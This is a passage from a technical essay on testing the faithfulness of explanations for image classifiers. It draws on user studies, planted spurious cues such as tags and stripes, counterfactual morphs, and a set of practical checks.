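SHAP was nearly exact, with an error of 0.001 on one model of house prices, compared with 0.111 for on-data Shapley values and 0.709 for LIME. Carmichael and Scheirer found the weaker on-data result surprising, but they defined the right answer as what the formula computes, which off-data Shapley values are meant to measure. The result of a test with a known answer therefore still depends on what the explanation is supposed to explain.

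### Two invented animals

The same idea works with people. For *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. One pair of legs is further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. When the legs are about halfway, the picture could show either animal, but colour gives a clue because Stretchies are more often red. The shape of the blocks tends to go with the position of the legs but doesn't help in these ambiguous cases, and posture and background are unrelated to the label.

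Because a program draws the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute while keeping the rest fixed and see how the trained network responded. Their network was invertible, so it could run backwards to turn a latent vector into the exact picture that produces it. This required no separate generator and introduced no reconstruction error. To make a morph, they moved the latent vector in the direction of the final layer's weights and ran the network backwards at each step.

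They randomly assigned 240 people to one of three displays. One showed these morphs, and another showed concepts, found automatically in the network, as rows of pictures with highlighted regions. The third was a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the network's score. Participants then rated each attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the network. After exclusions, 192 people remained. The table compares the measured effect of each attribute with the share of people who rated it correctly. R² measures how well the size and direction of a change in the attribute predict the change in the score.

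| Attribute | Labels flipped by changing only this | R² | Correct with morphs | Correct with plain grid | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 0.93 | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Posture (effects for bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | 79% | 96% | 19% |
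| All five | | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

With the concepts, people did worse than guessing and clearly worse than with the plain grid. Overall, the difference between the grid and the morphs was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The morphs helped people see that the legs and the colour were relevant, but misled some of them about the background. Twelve of the twenty-one people who noticed that the background changed along the strips concluded that it was relevant.

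A separate network trained to measure the attributes showed that the background did shift along a morph, by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.662 for the legs. So a morph can be exact at every step and still draw attention to a feature that hardly matters.

The right answers are also less clear-cut than the scoring implies. Changing the block shape flipped 3.9% of labels and bending the animal flipped 3.6%, yet the study counted shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant. The difference is that changing the shape pushed the score in a consistent direction and bending didn't. Someone could still reasonably call posture relevant because it sometimes changes the label.

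### Cues that nobody suspects

Sixt and colleagues told participants which five attributes to consider, but an engineer checking a real classifier has no such list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting a misleading cue in the training pictures of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

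To confirm that a classifier relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the classifier had put in other classes. If more than 85% of the labels switched to the cue's class, they called the model spurious. For a model to count as normal, fewer than 10% could switch for every cue and class. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model: attributions, scores for user-defined concepts, and rankings of influential training examples.

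Attributions highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they did so for normal models too. For photographs of dogs, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heat map resembled one that marks only the tag. The four attribution methods scored 0.71–0.88 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.73–0.81 for the model that ignored it. The concept scores gave fewer false alarms and revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but only when someone tested for them. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background.

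In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. Those not warned about misleading cues gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 when shown any of the explanations and 4 when shown none. Among those warned, only the group shown concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2. These ratings indirectly measure what people noticed. Sixt and colleagues found in their own pilot studies that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

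Both studies date from 2022, and neither appears to have a direct replication from 2025 or 2026. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) soon argued that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. The later study closest in design, *Do explanations expose bias?* by Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, asked 40 people to compare heat maps from fair and biased face-recognition models.

Newer tests of automated searches are more encouraging. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five planted cues, of which classifiers learned to use four. The method clearly identified three of those four and raised no false alarms. It described the fourth, wind, too vaguely as a continuous sound.

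In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (October 2026) extended DiDAE to search thousands of latent directions for those that change a classifier's answer. They had planted water jets as a cue for "fireboat". The jet direction ranked first, with 444 flips in a linear surrogate of the classifier, and a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" ranked second, with 309. They then generated the images, ran the real classifier on them, and checked that the intended feature had changed. Of these flips, 92 survived for the jet but only 4 for "hertfordshire".

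This is a good reason to query the real model instead of its surrogate. It is weaker evidence that users would find an unknown cue, because the team had planted the jet using the same latent direction that the search recovered, and the first author judged which directions were misleading. However, the search also found a cue that nobody had planted, in a classifier trained on ordinary photographs that used a view down a railway track as evidence for "freight car".

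### What would a faithful counterfactual have to satisfy?

Bender and colleagues also set out three conditions for a counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ of an input *x* to be faithful:

1. Realism: $\tilde{x}$ lies on the data manifold.
2. Stability: realistic inputs within a small radius of $\tilde{x}$ also get the new label.
3. Alignment: the change points along *w*, the direction at right angles to the local decision boundary, so that $|\cos(x - \tilde{x},\ w)| \approx 1$.

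The third condition can distinguish the ears classifier from the others. Its *w* is (1, 0), so giving the dog a cat's ears has a cosine of 1 with *w*, while turning it into a complete cat has a cosine of 0.71. But if ears and muzzles always vary together, the dog with a cat's ears fails the first condition. No counterfactual can then fully satisfy both conditions, which is the same conflict as the one between on-data and off-data Shapley values.

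Since nobody knows the manifold of real photographs, the researchers use two proxies from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025). The non-adversarial rate again checks whether a change of label carries over to a copy of the classifier, but it leaves out counterfactuals that never changed the original's label:

$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals that flip both classifiers}}{\text{counterfactuals that flip the explained classifier}}$$

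The other proxy, unbiasedness, requires two features known in advance, such as hair colour and sex. Researchers take real pictures where the two features suggest different labels and find which feature the classifier follows more often. If it follows sex in 80% of these pictures, sex should change at least as much as hair colour in 80% of the counterfactuals. The score is the smaller of these two shares divided by the larger, so it would be 0.5 if sex changed at least as much in 40% of the counterfactuals, and 0.8 if it did in all of them. Unbiasedness comes closer than the first proxy to measuring what the classifier relies on, but it evaluates a whole set of counterfactuals rather than each one, and it doesn't detect reliance on a third feature.

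The transfer test can be too lenient. On the task of recognising blond hair, SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5%, compared with 82.7% for DiDAE, although Bender and colleagues found that SCE often painted masks and textures that don't look like real faces. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same photographs passes the test, and a method that returns the same typical blond person for every input can pass it too.

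It can also be too strict. A copy trained to imitate the circle model *g* on real inputs could easily end up as *f*, which lacks the bump, so the test would reject *g*'s counterfactual at (0.8, 0.2) as adversarial. Yet the counterfactual correctly shows a quirk of *g*, and a tester looking for faults would want to see it. When a flip doesn't transfer, it may be a faithful account of something that only the explained model does. (ECCCo's unfaithfulness score, which uses samples from the explained model, at least avoids this particular error.)

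Bender and colleagues acknowledge that meaningless edits can pass the test, and they give more weight to whether the counterfactuals help repair the classifier. On the blond-hair task, retraining with DiDAE's pictures removed 35.5% of the average error across groups, compared with 23.4% for SCE. The transfer scores ranked the two methods in the opposite order. But pictures can be useful for training without explaining the original classifier's decisions.

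### Five checks on a morph

No single measure can determine whether an interpolated explanation is faithful, so it makes sense to run several checks that fail for different reasons. I list them roughly in order of effort.

| Check | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|
| Score the original endpoints and their reconstructions | The scores differ by much of the change that the morph is supposed to explain |
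| Make the morph again with another generator | Different features seem to matter |
| Randomise the model's weights, or use a model that relies on something else | The explanation stays the same |
| Change one attribute at a time in real inputs | A feature that stands out in the morph has little effect, or one that viewers overlooked has a large effect |
| Predict the model's output for new real inputs | People do no better with the explanation than without it |

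A planted cue shows how the checks work together. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, pasted a copyright tag into the corner of photographs of faces and made its opacity depend partly on whether the person was smiling. Suppose that a classifier trained on such photographs computes

$$\text{score} = 0.3\,m + 0.7\,c,$$

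where *m* runs from 0 for a neutral mouth to 1 for a full smile, and *c* is the opacity of the tag. It answers "smiling" above 0.5. A morph leads from a neutral face without a tag to a smiling face with a solid one, and a viewer who watches the mouth concludes that the classifier recognises smiles.

**Endpoints.** The original photographs score 0 and 1. Suppose the generator draws the solid tag at only 40% opacity. The last picture then scores 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58, which is still enough to change the label, so the error is easy to miss. Comparing the reconstruction with the photograph reveals the faded tag and the 0.42 drop in score. Some diffusion methods store the noise from every step so that they can reproduce the original exactly. That removes this error at the endpoint, but the invertible network's drifting backgrounds show that exact reconstruction isn't sufficient.

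One test is to repeat the interpolation with a different generator. A generator trained on faces without tags changes only the mouth. Its strip ends at a score of 0.3 and the label never changes, so the smile alone can't account for the first result. If the second generator had learned from the same tagged photographs, both strips would show the tag and the smile together, and their agreement would be little evidence that the explanation is faithful.

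A disagreement between generators also doesn't show which one is right. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) compares two methods for making faces look older. One of them, ACE, gave some women dark patches on the chin, which the paper attributes to the link between beards and age among men. The paper treats these patches as a fault of ACE, but if the classifier had learned the same link, the patches would correctly point to it and the other method's cleaner pictures would leave it out. Running the classifier on real photographs with such patches added would help show whether it had learned the link.

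One test is to explain another model with the same generator. Suppose a second classifier, trained without tags, has the score *m*. The first generator ties tags to smiles, so this classifier's morph again shows both changing. Both classifiers get the same pictures, though one mostly uses the tag and the other ignores it, so the pictures can't show which cue either one uses.

Randomising the weights, as in the earlier test of Manifold IG, is a cruder version of this check. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed randomisation for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Comparing against a trained model that uses a known, different cue is more demanding, because even a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass the randomisation test.

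**One attribute at a time.** Erasing the tag from real photographs, or pasting it in, changes *c* and leaves the face alone. For the mouth, one can use two photographs of the same person, taken under the same conditions. The scores are:

| | No tag | Solid tag |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | 0 | 0.7 |
| Smiling face | 0.3 | 1 |

Adding the tag changes the label of both faces, while adding a smile changes neither, which is the most direct evidence against the viewer's conclusion. Someone has to suspect the tag before running this test, so it helps to compare the endpoints first. The test also works best when the cue and the label sometimes occur without each other in real data, since otherwise the edited photograph shows a combination the model would never receive.

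Some attributes are too hard to edit by hand. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a generator to change one suspect variable in an X-ray, which can reveal a model's reliance on that variable without an unbiased test set. Under the strongest bias, the change rate was 0.593 for the untreated model and 0.115 after training with counterfactuals. However, the method assumes that no unobserved factor affects the result, and the first two checks apply again because it uses a generator.

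The last check is whether the explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do in new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets up this test for language models in two phases. A predictor sees an input, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the model's answer to the changed question, first without an explanation and then with one. Any improvement is due to the explanation, provided the predictor doesn't also get better with practice.

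*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an image version of this test, in which separate groups of people study five examples and then predict the classifier's output for seven new ones. One group sees no explanations, and another sees heat maps unrelated to the classifier. The group with unrelated heat maps did worse than the group with no explanations, so an uninformative picture can hurt people's predictions. *ConSim* (2025) automates this kind of test for concept-based explanations, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors. Automation makes large tests practical, but a language model's success doesn't guarantee that people would understand the explanation.

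The choice of new cases matters as much as the choice of predictor, because the test needs plenty of real cases in which the competing explanations predict different labels. Suppose the tag is either absent or solid, and matches the smile in 90 of 100 photographs. Someone who goes by the smile will predict the classifier's label correctly 90 times, which looks like a success, while someone who goes by the tag will be right all 100 times. If the tag matches the smile in only half of the photographs, the first person will be right only 50 times and the second will still be right every time.
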